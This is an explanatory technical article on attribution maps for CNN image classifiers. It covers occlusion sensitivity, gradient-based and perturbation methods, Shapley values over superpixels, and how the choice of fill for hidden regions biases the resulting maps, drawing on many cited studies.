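# Occlusion sensitivity maps and gradient-based attribution for explaining CNN image classifiers

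## What an attribution map is and what makes it faithful

An attribution map assigns each pixel or region of an image a number for its contribution to one output of a neural network. Researchers and engineers use these maps to find out why an image classifier chose a label, for example whether a network labelled a photograph "wolf" because of the animal, the snow behind it or a watermark in the corner. Occlusion sensitivity produces a map by hiding one part of the image at a time and measuring how much the output changes. Gradient-based attribution sends a signal backward through the network, from the output to the pixels. Both methods produce a coloured overlay on the photograph, but the two overlays often highlight different parts of the image.

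### The classifier

A convolutional neural network (CNN) passes pixel values through a stack of layers to produce one score per class. *Image Classification with CNNs*, a Stanford lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), uses the example of a 32-by-32-pixel image with three colour channels. A convolutional layer slides a small filter over the image, say 5 by 5 pixels and three channels deep. At each position, the layer multiplies the filter's 75 weights by the 75 values underneath, sums the products and adds a constant called the bias. The results form a 28-by-28 grid, with high values where the image resembles the filter's pattern. Each layer has many filters, and training sets their weights. The rectified linear unit (ReLU) then replaces negative values with zero, and pooling layers shrink the grids, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each small block. Filters near the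 input often respond to edges and colour contrasts, and deeper ones to larger structures such as eyes or letters. The last layers produce one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

The softmax step matters for explanation because it makes each class's probability depend on every class's logit. Suppose a network gives "wolf" and "husky" a logit of 2 each, so that each has a probability of 50%. If hiding a patch lowers the husky logit to 0 and leaves the wolf logit unchanged, the wolf probability rises to 88%. A map of the wolf probability would mark that patch as evidence against "wolf", while a map of the wolf logit would leave it blank. Readers therefore need to know which quantity a map describes.

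According to the lecture, CNNs dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020, and transformers have since replaced them as the dominant architecture. Most of the methods and tests for attribution maps were developed in the CNN period or build on work from it.

### Attribution, baseline and completeness

An image x consists of N numbers x₁, …, x_N, and S(x) is the network's output for one chosen class. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) defines an attribution method as a procedure that assigns each input xᵢ a contribution Rᵢ to S(x). An attribution map displays these contributions in the shape of the image, usually with red for pixels that raise the class score and blue for pixels that lower it.

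A contribution can only be measured by comparison. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they implicitly imagine the same situation without that cause. For a network, a second input x′, called the baseline, represents the situation without the cause. In object recognition, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image, for which the network's score for the class is close to zero. Others use a grey image, a blurred copy of the photograph or an average over the training data.

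Many methods aim to share out the whole difference between the two outputs:

R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N = S(x) − S(x′)

An attribution map is complete if its values add up to the difference between the class score for the image and the class score for a baseline input. Completeness is also called summation-to-delta, efficiency or local accuracy, depending on the method and the field. If the baseline score is near zero, the values add up to roughly the class score itself.

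The choice of baseline can change the map even when the network and the image stay fixed. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example f = x₁·x₂, with both inputs equal to 1. Against the baseline (0, 0), whichever input changes last raises the output from 0 to 1, so averaging over the two orders credits each input with one half. Against the baseline (1, 0), x₁ already equals 1, so x₂ gets all the credit. Both attributions are complete and correct for their respective baselines.

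Completeness is a weak guarantee because checking the sum can catch errors in the calculation but can't show that the credit went to the right pixels. A rule that gave the entire difference to the top-left pixel of every image would be complete. A sensible measurement can also be incomplete. In the same example, setting either input to zero reduces the output to zero, so removing inputs one at a time credits each with 1, and the credits add up to 2 even though the difference is 1.

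### Faithful maps and plausible maps

The usual terms for the ways an attribution map can be "right" come from research on language models. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. An explanation can have either one without the other.

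An attribution map can look convincing without being faithful, as a deliberately bad classifier shows. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) trained a simple linear classifier, using features from an early layer of a pretrained CNN, to tell wolves from huskies. They chose the 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in front of snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light patch at the bottom of the picture, regardless of the animal's appearance. A faithful map of this classifier highlights the snow, even though it looks broken to someone expecting ears and a muzzle. A map that highlighted the ears and muzzle would look excellent but misrepresent what the classifier used.

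The researchers then showed ten of the model's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Before seeing any explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow or background as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the cue. The sample was small and the model's flaw was severe, but the explanations were useful here because they looked wrong. More plausible-looking explanations would not have reduced the students' misplaced trust.

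Ordinary networks also rely on backgrounds, though less completely. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of photographs from ImageNet, the standard collection for training image classifiers, and sorted the pictures into nine broad classes. Networks trained on backgrounds alone reached about 40 to 50% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. This shows that backgrounds carry information, but not that normally trained networks use it. To test that, the researchers pasted objects onto new backgrounds. Networks trained on the whole of ImageNet scored 6 to 14 percentage points lower when the new background came from a random class than when it came from the object's own class. Classifiers trained on the unaltered nine-class pictures needed the background to classify about 35% of the test images correctly. More accurate networks tended to depend on backgrounds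 less, but all of those tested still used them.

Attribution cannot determine whether a network ought to use the background. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) shows a dog that is nearly impossible to identify without the people around it, and a cheetah photographed after a snowfall in South Africa, where the setting suggests a snow leopard. A faithful map should show a network's reliance on context in both pictures, even though the context helps in the first and misleads in the second.

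In the wolf example, the researchers knew what the classifier relied on because they had planted it, but normally nobody knows. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* has a photograph of a dog sitting with a book, which a CNN labels "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, highlights only the area of the book. The map may be wrong, or the network may really have responded to the book, absurd as that would be. We can't tell which from the picture. Sundararajan and colleagues name this as the main obstacle to evaluating maps, because an odd result may come from the network, from the attribution method or, where a test alters the image, from the alteration.

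Asking people which map looks best does not show which map is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because anyone who knew enough about how the model works to judge would not need the explanation. They also reject comparison with human-drawn answers, such as an outline of the object, because these show what the model should use rather than what it does use. The argument seems right for networks in general use, but it is weaker when an experimenter has built the cue into the training data and so knows, at least roughly, what the network learned.

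Training a network to produce better attribution maps can also improve the maps far more than the network's accuracy. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, placed pictures of clothing on unrelated backgrounds and added misleading cues: a coloured square in the corner, a background that matched the class, or a tint over the whole image. They then trained networks with an extra penalty when the attribution map highlighted areas outside the garment. The penalties moved up to 14 percentage points more of the attribution onto the garment on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Changing the training images, most effectively by removing the background, raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average and measurably increased the networks' reliance on the garment, although the penalties would have looked better to someone who checked only the maps.

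Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour on a particular input. "Behaviour" is easier to work with than "reasoning", because anyone can observe it by changing the input and reading the output. But whether a map appears faithful can depend on which change is made. For example, a network might recognise a bicycle from either wheel, while the map marks only the front one. The bicycle score stays high when everything except the front wheel is hidden, which counts in the map's favour, but it also stays high when only the front wheel is hidden, which counts against the map. Shanklin and colleagues prove that standard measures of these two kinds can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude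 that the general idea of faithfulness leaves some choices open, and that these have to be made according to the explanation's purpose.

A verdict of "faithful" or "unfaithful" is of little use, because any map compresses millions of operations into one number per pixel and so will mislead on some images. Jacovi and Goldberg instead propose judging the degree to which a method is faithful for particular models and kinds of input.

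### How steep, or how much

Some of the disagreement between maps disappears once it is clear what each one measures. Ancona and colleagues explain the main distinction with money. Suppose that two investments, x₁ and x₂, determine a person's total capital in ten years:

C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂

The slopes are enough to decide where the next dollar should go, without knowing how much the person has already invested. Another dollar adds $1.05 in the first investment and $10 in the second, so the second is much better.

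Now suppose that the person put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, and asks where the final $115,000 came from. Against a baseline of no investment, the first contributed 1.05 × 100,000 = $105,000 and the second 10 × 1,000 = $10,000. (The paper mistakenly prints the second figure as 1,000, but its own total requires 10,000.) The order has reversed, although the model is the same and both calculations are correct.

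The slope measures how the class score would respond to a tiny change in a pixel. It is the right quantity for changing the output while altering the image as little as possible, as attackers do to fool a classifier. The contribution measures how much the pixel's actual value added to the score compared with its baseline value. Ancona and colleagues call slopes local attributions and contributions global attributions, although "global" still refers to a single image. They regard contributions as what people usually want from an explanation, and asking which regions drove a decision does mean asking about contributions.

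With investments, multiplying the slope by the amount gives the contribution. In a CNN, the slope changes between the baseline and the image, and it may have dropped to zero at the image even though the region in question supplied most of the score. A map of slopes can therefore be accurate and still mislead a reader who takes it for a map of contributions.

### Two ways to compute a map

Perturbation methods change the input and run the network again. The best-known example is occlusion. Zeiler and Fergus introduced its standard form, in which they slid a grey patch across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. Perturbation methods need no access to the network's internals, and every value in the map is a measured change in output. They are slow because each hidden region requires another run. Ancona and colleagues report that a single image can take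 hours in extreme cases.

Backward methods start at the output and pass a signal back through the layers to the pixels. They give every pixel a value using one forward and one backward pass, or a modest number of them, but these values are harder to tie to any particular change in the output. The simplest backward method computes the gradient, the slope of the class score with respect to each pixel.

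*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduced DeepLIFT, which is usually grouped with the gradient-based methods, although it does not strictly propagate gradients. It compares each unit's activity on the image with its activity on a baseline, and passes back ratios of these finite differences instead of slopes. Ancona and colleagues proved that one version of DeepLIFT is equivalent to backpropagation with a different quantity in place of the slope at each nonlinear step, which explains the grouping. This substitution lets DeepLIFT estimate contributions rather than slopes, with about as much computation as a plain gradient map.

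## How an occlusion map is made

Making an occlusion map requires choosing how large a patch to slide over the image, how far to move it each time, which output to record and what to put in place of the hidden pixels. Each choice can change which region appears most important.

### The sliding patch

Take an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers, and a square patch 32 pixels wide.

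1. Run the network on the unaltered image x and record the score S(x) for the chosen class.
2. Place the patch in the top-left corner, replace the pixels under it with a fill such as uniform grey, run the network on the altered image and record the new score.
3. Move the patch 8 pixels to the right and repeat. At the end of each row, go back to the left edge, 8 pixels lower, and continue until the patch reaches the bottom-right corner.
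4. For each patch position w, calculate the drop in the score:

D(w) = S(x) − S(x with w hidden)

5. Give each pixel the average of D(w) over all the patch positions that covered it.

A positive value means that hiding the area lowered the score, so the area held evidence for the class, while a negative value means that hiding it raised the score.

The stride is the distance the patch moves at each step. With a stride of 8, the patch fits in (224 − 32)/8 + 1 = 25 positions across and 25 down, so the map takes 625 forward passes, or runs of the network, plus one for the unaltered image. A stride of 4 raises the number to 2,401 and a stride of 1 to 37,249. The passes are independent, so a graphics processor can process them in batches. Each pass also returns a score for every class, so the same passes produce maps for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, whereas a gradient map needs a new backward pass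 for each class.

The averaging in the last step smooths out the jumps between neighbouring positions. Most pixels lie under 16 patch positions, but a corner pixel lies under only one, so values near the border are based on fewer measurements. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) uses the same method with a 5-by-5 patch and a stride of 1, so the value for most pixels is the average of 25 drops in probability.

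### Object or background?

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know whether a classifier locates the object in a picture or only uses the surrounding context. Their eight-layer network had learned 1,000 classes from 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. They moved a grey square across three test images and drew two maps for each image. One map showed the probability of the correct class at each position of the square, and the other showed the most probable label at each position.

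The first image showed a Pomeranian with a tennis ball. The probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. The top label remained "Pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but changed to "tennis ball" when the square hid the face and left the ball visible. The correct label for the second image was "car wheel", and its probability fell most when the square covered the wheel. The third image showed an Afghan hound among several people, and the probability of the correct label fell most when the square covered the dog.

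For each image, Zeiler and Fergus also recorded the activity of the fifth-layer filter that responded most strongly. In the car picture, that filter responded to the lettering on the car, although the output depended most on the wheel. In the Afghan hound picture, the chosen filter responded to the people's faces. The strongest activity inside a network can therefore come from something that matters little for the class, because the output combines many filters.

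These maps are easy to misread because Zeiler and Fergus plotted the remaining probability, not the drop, so the important areas have the lowest values. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017), which discusses the same maps, warns that the colour at a region shows the result when that region is hidden. It also notes that the network confused the Afghan hound with an "ice lolly" and suggests investigating this further. A map of the correct class's probability can show that something went wrong, but the label map can also show which class the network chose instead.

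Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network was clearly localising the objects. The maps support this for the three pictures, since the correct class lost most of its probability when the object was hidden. They are weaker evidence that context didn't matter, because hiding one square of a lawn or street leaves plenty of it in view. Xiao and colleagues later swapped whole backgrounds and found that ImageNet classifiers do use them.

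### Which output to record

The change from "Pomeranian" to "tennis ball" involves two classes. As with the wolf and the husky, a probability map also reflects evidence about the rival class, which can reverse the ranking of two patches.

Suppose a network has only two classes, "dog" and "ball", and gives them logits of 5 and 3 for an image. Patch A covers part of the dog's face, and hiding it lowers the dog logit to 4. Patch B covers some fur beside the ball, and hiding it leaves the dog logit unchanged but raises the ball logit to 5.

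| | Dog logit | Ball logit | Probability of "dog" | Log-odds of "dog" (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | 5 | 3 | 0.881 | 2.89 |
| Patch A hidden | 4 | 3 | 0.731 | 1.44 |
| Patch B hidden | 5 | 5 | 0.500 | 0 |

Patch A holds evidence for "dog", and patch B holds evidence against "ball". A map of the dog logit ranks A first, because hiding A lowers the logit by 1 and hiding B doesn't change it. A map of the dog probability ranks B first, because hiding B lowers the probability by 0.381, compared with 0.150 for A.

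*Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) shows the same effect in a real network. For a photograph of elephants, the network's three highest-scoring classes were all kinds of elephant. Their logit maps looked much alike because the same features support all three classes. The probability maps differed, and showed that the ears distinguished the top class from the other two. Logit maps are therefore better for finding what counts as evidence for a class, and probability maps for finding why the network scored that class above the others.

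Zintgraf and colleagues measured the change on a third scale, the log-odds. Their method, prediction difference analysis, builds on earlier work by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko. It gives each patch w a weight of evidence for class c:

WE(w) = log₂ odds(c | x) − log₂ odds(c | x without w), where odds = p/(1 − p)

In the example with the dog and the ball, the weight of evidence is 1.44 for patch A and 2.89 for patch B. Log-odds increase with probability, so the two measures rank individual patches in the same order, but they space them differently. Suppose a class starts with a probability of 0.999, and hiding one patch lowers it to 0.99 while hiding another lowers it to 0.9. The second drop is eleven times as large as the first in probability, but only about twice as large in log-odds (6.8 versus 3.3). A probability map of a very confident prediction can therefore look almost empty except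 for one or two spots, even if hiding other areas also weakens the evidence considerably. Because log-odds are infinite when p is 0 or 1, Zintgraf and colleagues first replace p with (pN + 1)/(N + K), where N is the number of training images and K is the number of classes.

For the "without w" term in the formula, the method also replaces the grey square with several plausible contents for the patch and averages the resulting probabilities. Its maps show whether each region counts for or against a class. In a picture of a cockatoo, the face counted strongly for "cockatoo" and parts of the body counted against it. The researchers suggest this is most likely because those parts were evidence for the network's second choice, "white wolf".

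There is no standard choice of which output to measure. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* measures the drop in probability, while *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) uses the logit of the target class. Two occlusion maps of the same network can therefore differ even when they use the same patch.

### How large the patch should be

Ancona and colleagues covered parts of the same photograph with grey squares of different sizes. The larger squares produced maps that concentrated on the main subject, while the maps from small squares spread importance over the picture.

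Hiding a few pixels usually removes very little information. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) observe in *RISE* that a good classifier can often use the surroundings to make up for a small blurred area. A larger patch can hide a whole eye or wheel, and the effect of hiding 100 pixels together isn't the sum of the effects of hiding each one alone.

Zintgraf and colleagues were surprised to find that removing a single pixel made a difference, but the signs in the single-pixel maps were hard to interpret. Wider patches made the maps smoother and easier to read, but very wide ones made them blurry. They chose patches of 10 by 10 pixels for ImageNet. They also stress that the maps for different patch sizes are not averages of one another, so smoothing a fine map doesn't produce the coarse one.

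The averaging step blurs the map. Suppose the score depends on one tiny detail, and every 32-pixel patch covering it causes the same drop. Half of the patches that cover a pixel 16 pixels to the right also cover the detail, so that pixel receives half the credit although it contributes nothing. A map made with such a patch cannot show whether a network relied on a dog's eye or on the fur next to it. Smaller patches would reduce the blur, but might no longer remove enough to change the output. Objects and their parts vary in size, so a single patch size will suit some of them badly.

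Fine maps also take a lot of computation. With a 10-pixel patch and a stride of 1, a 224-pixel image has 215 × 215 = 46,225 patch positions. Prediction difference analysis runs the network ten times at each position, or about 460,000 times in total. On the graphics hardware of the time, Zintgraf and colleagues needed an average of 20 minutes per image for AlexNet, 30 for GoogLeNet and 70 for VGG, three widely used CNNs.

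### Random masks

Hiding one patch at a time can miss evidence that appears twice in the image, such as the two wheels of a bicycle. Several methods therefore hide many regions at once.

RISE, by Petsiuk and colleagues, does this at random. It draws a 7-by-7 grid and switches each cell on or off with equal probability. It then enlarges the grid to slightly more than the size of the image, with soft transitions between the cells, and crops it at a random offset. Multiplying the image by this mask darkens about half of it. The network scores the masked image, and the whole procedure starts again with a new mask. After N masks M₁, …, M_N, the value of pixel i is

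Rᵢ ≈ (1 / (N · E[M])) · Σₖ S(x masked by Mₖ) · Mₖ(i)

where E[M] is the average value of the mask, here one half. Apart from the soft edges, this is the average score of all the masked images in which pixel i was visible. The coarse grid serves two purposes. Switching pixels on and off independently would produce speckled images that can make a network's output jump erratically, and it would leave far too many possible masks to sample properly.

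In the bicycle example, suppose the score is 1 if at least one wheel is visible and 0 otherwise, and that the masks show each wheel half the time, independently of the other. The score is 1 whenever either wheel is visible, so the pixels of both wheels get a value of 1. A background pixel gets 0.75, because three of the four equally likely combinations show at least one wheel. The map now marks both wheels, which hiding them one at a time would not have done.

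When the masks show each pixel half the time, a pixel's value equals the average score over all masks plus half the difference that showing the pixel makes. An irrelevant pixel therefore gets the average score, not zero, which is why the background has a value of 0.75. The ranking of pixels is meaningful, but the values are not contributions and do not add up to the output.

Petsiuk and colleagues describe a photograph of several sheep in which a network also detected a cow. RISE's map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that black sheep may have been rare in the training data. This is plausible, but the map alone shows only which animal the network mistook for a cow.

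RISE needs thousands of forward passes per image. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, and some maps still had noisy backgrounds, particularly when objects differed in size. They compared RISE with a sliding patch by blacking out pixels in each map's order of importance and averaging the probability of the class as they did so. With ResNet50, the average was 0.108 for RISE and 0.142 for the sliding patch, where lower is better. However, RISE used about 18 times as many passes, since a 64-pixel patch with a stride of 8 needs only 441. Part of its advantage may come from the extra passes or from the very large patch it was compared with, rather than from the random masks.

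### Optimised masks

Instead of sampling masks and averaging, one can search for the single mask that has the greatest effect. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, describe two versions of the search. In the "deletion game", the aim is to hide as little as possible while destroying the class score. In the "preservation game", it is to keep as little as possible while maintaining the score. For deletion, each pixel has a mask value mᵢ between 0 (fully hidden) and 1 (untouched), and the search minimises

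λ · Σᵢ (1 − mᵢ) + S(x masked by m)

The first term is a penalty for each hidden pixel, scaled by λ, and the second is the classifier's score with those pixels hidden.

Without restrictions, this search can produce masks that change the network's output without hiding the object. In a photograph of a cup, the mask added swirls along the rim but left the cup visible. In another picture, it created sharp artefacts in the sky instead of hiding the pole. To prevent this, Fong and Vedaldi optimise a coarse 28-by-28 mask, enlarge it, penalise ragged edges and shift the image slightly during the search. These restrictions make such masks harder to find but don't rule them out.

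Anyone can check the resulting map by editing the image. For a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon instead of the jar full of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi then hid each object by hand and confirmed that hiding the spoon lowered the score more. They found that spoons seemed to be more common than jars in ImageNet's pictures of chocolate sauce. They also used the masks to test whether eyes matter more than feet in classifying animals. In 3,558 photographs from 76 classes, the masks hid eyes more strongly than feet in every class on average, by a wide margin for tigers and only barely for bison.

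Optimising a mask takes 300 rounds, each with a forward and a backward pass. The search follows the gradient of the score, so it needs access to the network's internals, although Fong and Vedaldi present it as a method for black boxes. The method is partly occlusion and partly gradient-based, because it hides real pixels but uses gradients to choose which ones.

The result also depends on λ, and there is no obvious way to weigh hidden pixels against lost probability. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) removed this choice by fixing the area. The method searches for the mask that keeps, say, 5% of the image and gives the highest logit, then repeats the search for 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The smallest mask that reaches the logit of the full image becomes the explanation. At 1,600 rounds per area, the six searches take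 9,600 rounds.

In a photograph of a porcupine, a region covering about 15% of the image scored higher than the whole photograph. The best mask identifies a region that is enough for the class, but it doesn't show that the network relied on that region alone. For a bicycle, a preservation mask needs to keep only one wheel, and either one will do, while a deletion mask has to hide both.

### Shapley values over superpixels

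Neither random nor optimised masks divide the score among the regions. Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, do. A game has n players and a function v(S) that gives the payoff when only the players in the group S take part. The Shapley value of a player is the average amount by which the payoff rises when that player joins, taken over every order in which all the players could join:

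φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all groups S that do not contain player i. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, and the second is what i adds to S.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made Shapley values a standard way to explain individual predictions. For an image, the players are regions, and v(S) is the class score when only the regions in S are visible. *Seeing Through Distractions* defines v(S) as the logit when a fixed baseline replaces every region outside S. Shapley values are complete, meaning that they add up to the score for the full image minus the score for the fully hidden image. *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025) also states that a player that never affects the payoff gets zero, and that a player's value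 cannot fall if its contributions stay the same or grow. Shapley values are the only additive division with all these properties.

With the bicycle, whichever wheel appears first raises the score from 0 to 1, and the other then adds nothing. Each wheel comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.5 and the background gets 0. Hiding a single region corresponds to only one term of the Shapley sum, the one in which all the other regions are present, and for n regions that term has a weight of 1/n. The remaining terms measure what the region adds when some or all of the other regions are missing, so they can capture its contribution when a second copy of the same evidence is absent.

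Computing exact Shapley values for n regions takes 2ⁿ forward passes, one for each possible group of regions, so each additional region doubles the number. An image has far too many pixels to treat each one as a region, so researchers first divide it into superpixels, groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (2025) computed exact values for a ResNet18 to measure the errors of faster approximations, and divided each ImageNet picture into 14 superpixels, which takes 2¹⁴ = 16,384 passes. With 64 superpixels, a computer processing 1,000 images per second would need more than 500 million years. In practice, people estimate the values from a sample of groups, for instance with Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP, which fits a weighted linear model to the sampled scores.

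All the pixels in a superpixel receive the same value, so if one includes both the edge of a dog's ear and some of the wall behind it, more computation will not separate the two. The values also don't identify the smallest set of regions that would be enough for the classifier to predict the class. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* that a region can have a high average contribution and still add nothing once a similar region is visible.

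For that purpose, recent work often uses a greedy search. It starts with everything hidden, reveals the superpixel that raises the score most, and then retests the remaining ones to choose the next. Once it has revealed the front wheel of the bicycle, revealing the back wheel would add little to the score. In tests on a ResNet-101 with 64 superpixels per image, Gu and colleagues counted about 4,080 forward passes for this search. Starting from a promising group of regions found by sampling reduced the count to about 3,730 for correctly classified images. The greedy search can still miss the best small group, because it never reconsiders a region it has revealed, and two regions that matter only in combination may not raise the score when tested alone.

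## What to put in place of the hidden region

A CNN's filters need a number at every position, so hiding part of a photograph means replacing its pixels with others. Black and grey fills are not neutral, because real photographs contain black and grey things. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, conclude that no fill has a theoretical justification as truly uninformative.

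The main objection to occlusion maps is that the covering itself can affect the prediction. Suppose a grey square over a dog's ear lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.9 to 0.6. Part of the drop may come from losing the ear, and part from adding a sharp-edged grey square of a kind absent from the training photographs. The map attributes the whole 0.3 to the ear. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes the same problem in tests that delete parts of the input, where the drop reflects both the importance of the deleted part and distribution shift, the difference between the altered inputs and those the network learned from.

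The square's side effect can change the ranking of regions because it varies with the background. A grey square changes very little on a grey wall but adds four strong edges on bright grass.

### Missingness bias

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured how much the fill affects a network's predictions. They divided each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and blacked out more and more of them before running ResNet-50, a widely used CNN. With half the patches black, the predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The network labeled a photograph of a flatworm a crossword puzzle, which an image covered in scattered black squares does resemble. Jain and colleagues call this effect missingness bias.

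Losing evidence can't explain most of these errors. The predictions also changed quickly when the researchers removed the least prominent patches first. Once a quarter of the image was black, the new labels were largely unrelated to what was still visible.

The bias also affects the maps. Jain and colleagues tested LIME, a method that hides random sets of regions and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. They ran it with eight fill colours and compared the top-ranked regions for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the rankings agreed little more than random ones would. When they blacked out the top-ranked regions, predictions changed about as fast with a random ranking as with LIME's. Masks optimised by Fong and Vedaldi's method did no better.

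Wang and Wang separated the two causes more directly. They set individual pixels to zero, either at random or in the order given by Grad-CAM, which marks connected areas. At first, the class score fell faster with the random pixels, which were scattered. They then picked pixels at random from within the area that Grad-CAM ranked highest, and the score fell faster than with either earlier order. Both the location of the hidden pixels and their scatter therefore contributed to the drop.

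These experiments hide far more of the image than Zeiler and Fergus's method does. A single 32-pixel square covers 2% of a 224-pixel image and doesn't make it look like a crossword. Jain and colleagues found less bias with very large patches. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) found that hiding scattered patches reduced ResNet-50's accuracy faster than hiding the most important regions, which usually form one connected area. The objection is therefore most serious for methods that hide many separate regions at once, such as Shapley values over small superpixels, and weaker for one sliding square.

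### Networks that can leave patches out

A vision transformer (ViT) does not need a fill. It cuts the image into patches, commonly 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that also records the patch's position. The later layers exchange information between tokens and accept any number of them, so a researcher can drop the tokens for the hidden region.

When Jain and colleagues removed image tokens from a small ViT, its predictions stayed spread over the classes. Even with large parts of the image gone, it usually kept its original label or switched to a related one. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows more images that ViTs classify correctly with tokens removed but ResNet-50 misclassifies with the same areas masked.

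Dropping tokens explains only part of the advantage, because the ViT also showed much less bias than ResNet-50 when both received blacked-out patches. Transformers can still be biased by missing patches. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a ViT that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan but changed its prediction to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant patches, although the tumour was still visible.

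None of this helps someone who has to explain a particular CNN. Balasubramanian and Feizi came close to the same result for CNNs with a technique called layer masking, which sends a mask through the network along with the image:

1. Before each convolution, erase the hidden area and fill a narrow strip along its edge with averages of the neighbouring visible values. This prevents the filters from responding to an artificial edge.
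2. Apply the convolution as usual.
3. Update the mask, so that an output position counts as visible if at least one of its inputs was visible.
4. At the final averaging layer, average only over the visible positions.

ResNet-50 still classified more than 70% of ImageNet images correctly with half of the patches removed at random. The technique still inserts a thin strip, but only to continue the surroundings. It also requires access to every layer, so it loses one of occlusion's main advantages.

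### Flat colours and blur

Most occlusion maps fill the hidden region with a flat colour, usually black or the dataset's average colour. Changing the colour does not remove the bias. Jain and colleagues found much the same pattern with the average colour, a random colour for each image and a random colour for each pixel.

A flat colour can also fail to hide the region's contents. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) used LIME to explain a network's prediction of "band-aid", testing eight rules for choosing the colour, such as the average of the region, of its neighbours or of the image border. The band-aid did not come out as the most important region under any of the eight rules. Lindl and colleagues say that LIME has trouble when the new colour resembles the old one, or when the region's outline reveals its contents. Greying out a superpixel that follows an object's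 edge leaves a recognisable silhouette. A square patch avoids this but mixes object and background.

Blur avoids hard edges but leaves some evidence in place. Jain and colleagues found less bias with a strong blur than with flat colours, but could still roughly tell what many completely blurred photographs showed. If a network can do the same, blurring a dog will barely lower the score for "dog", and the map will understate how much the network relies on the dog. *Don't Just Look, Intervene* (2026), which studies systems that answer questions about images, rejects both options because blur can preserve a region's meaning and a flat colour adds new meaning.

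### Ignoring or using the surroundings

Instead of using one fixed fill, a method can average the network's outputs over many possible fills, as prediction difference analysis does. If x_V stands for the visible pixels and H for the contents of the hidden region, the output with the region hidden is

f(x_V) = average of f(x_V, H), with H drawn from a distribution q

*Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) distinguishes two choices of q. Marginal replacement draws H from p(H), ignoring the rest of the image, for example by copying the same area from a random training photograph. Conditional replacement draws H from p(H | x_V), so the new contents could plausibly appear next to the visible pixels. Filling the region with the dataset's average colour is a crude form of marginal replacement. Classical inpainting,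 which spreads the surrounding colours into the gap, is a simple form of conditional replacement. Diffusion inpainting is a much more capable form, in which a generative model starts with random noise in the gap and removes it step by step until the result fits the surroundings.

Marginal replacement fills the hidden region with a patch from another photograph. The patch is natural in itself, but it may contradict the rest of the picture, for example by putting part of a truck in the middle of a dog. Blücher and colleagues found that this conflict sharply lowered the network's confidence in the original class.

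Conditional replacement has the opposite fault, since it can restore the evidence the method was supposed to remove. Balasubramanian and Feizi give the example of a dog's hidden snout, which the generator may replace with another snout if that is the most likely content for the gap.

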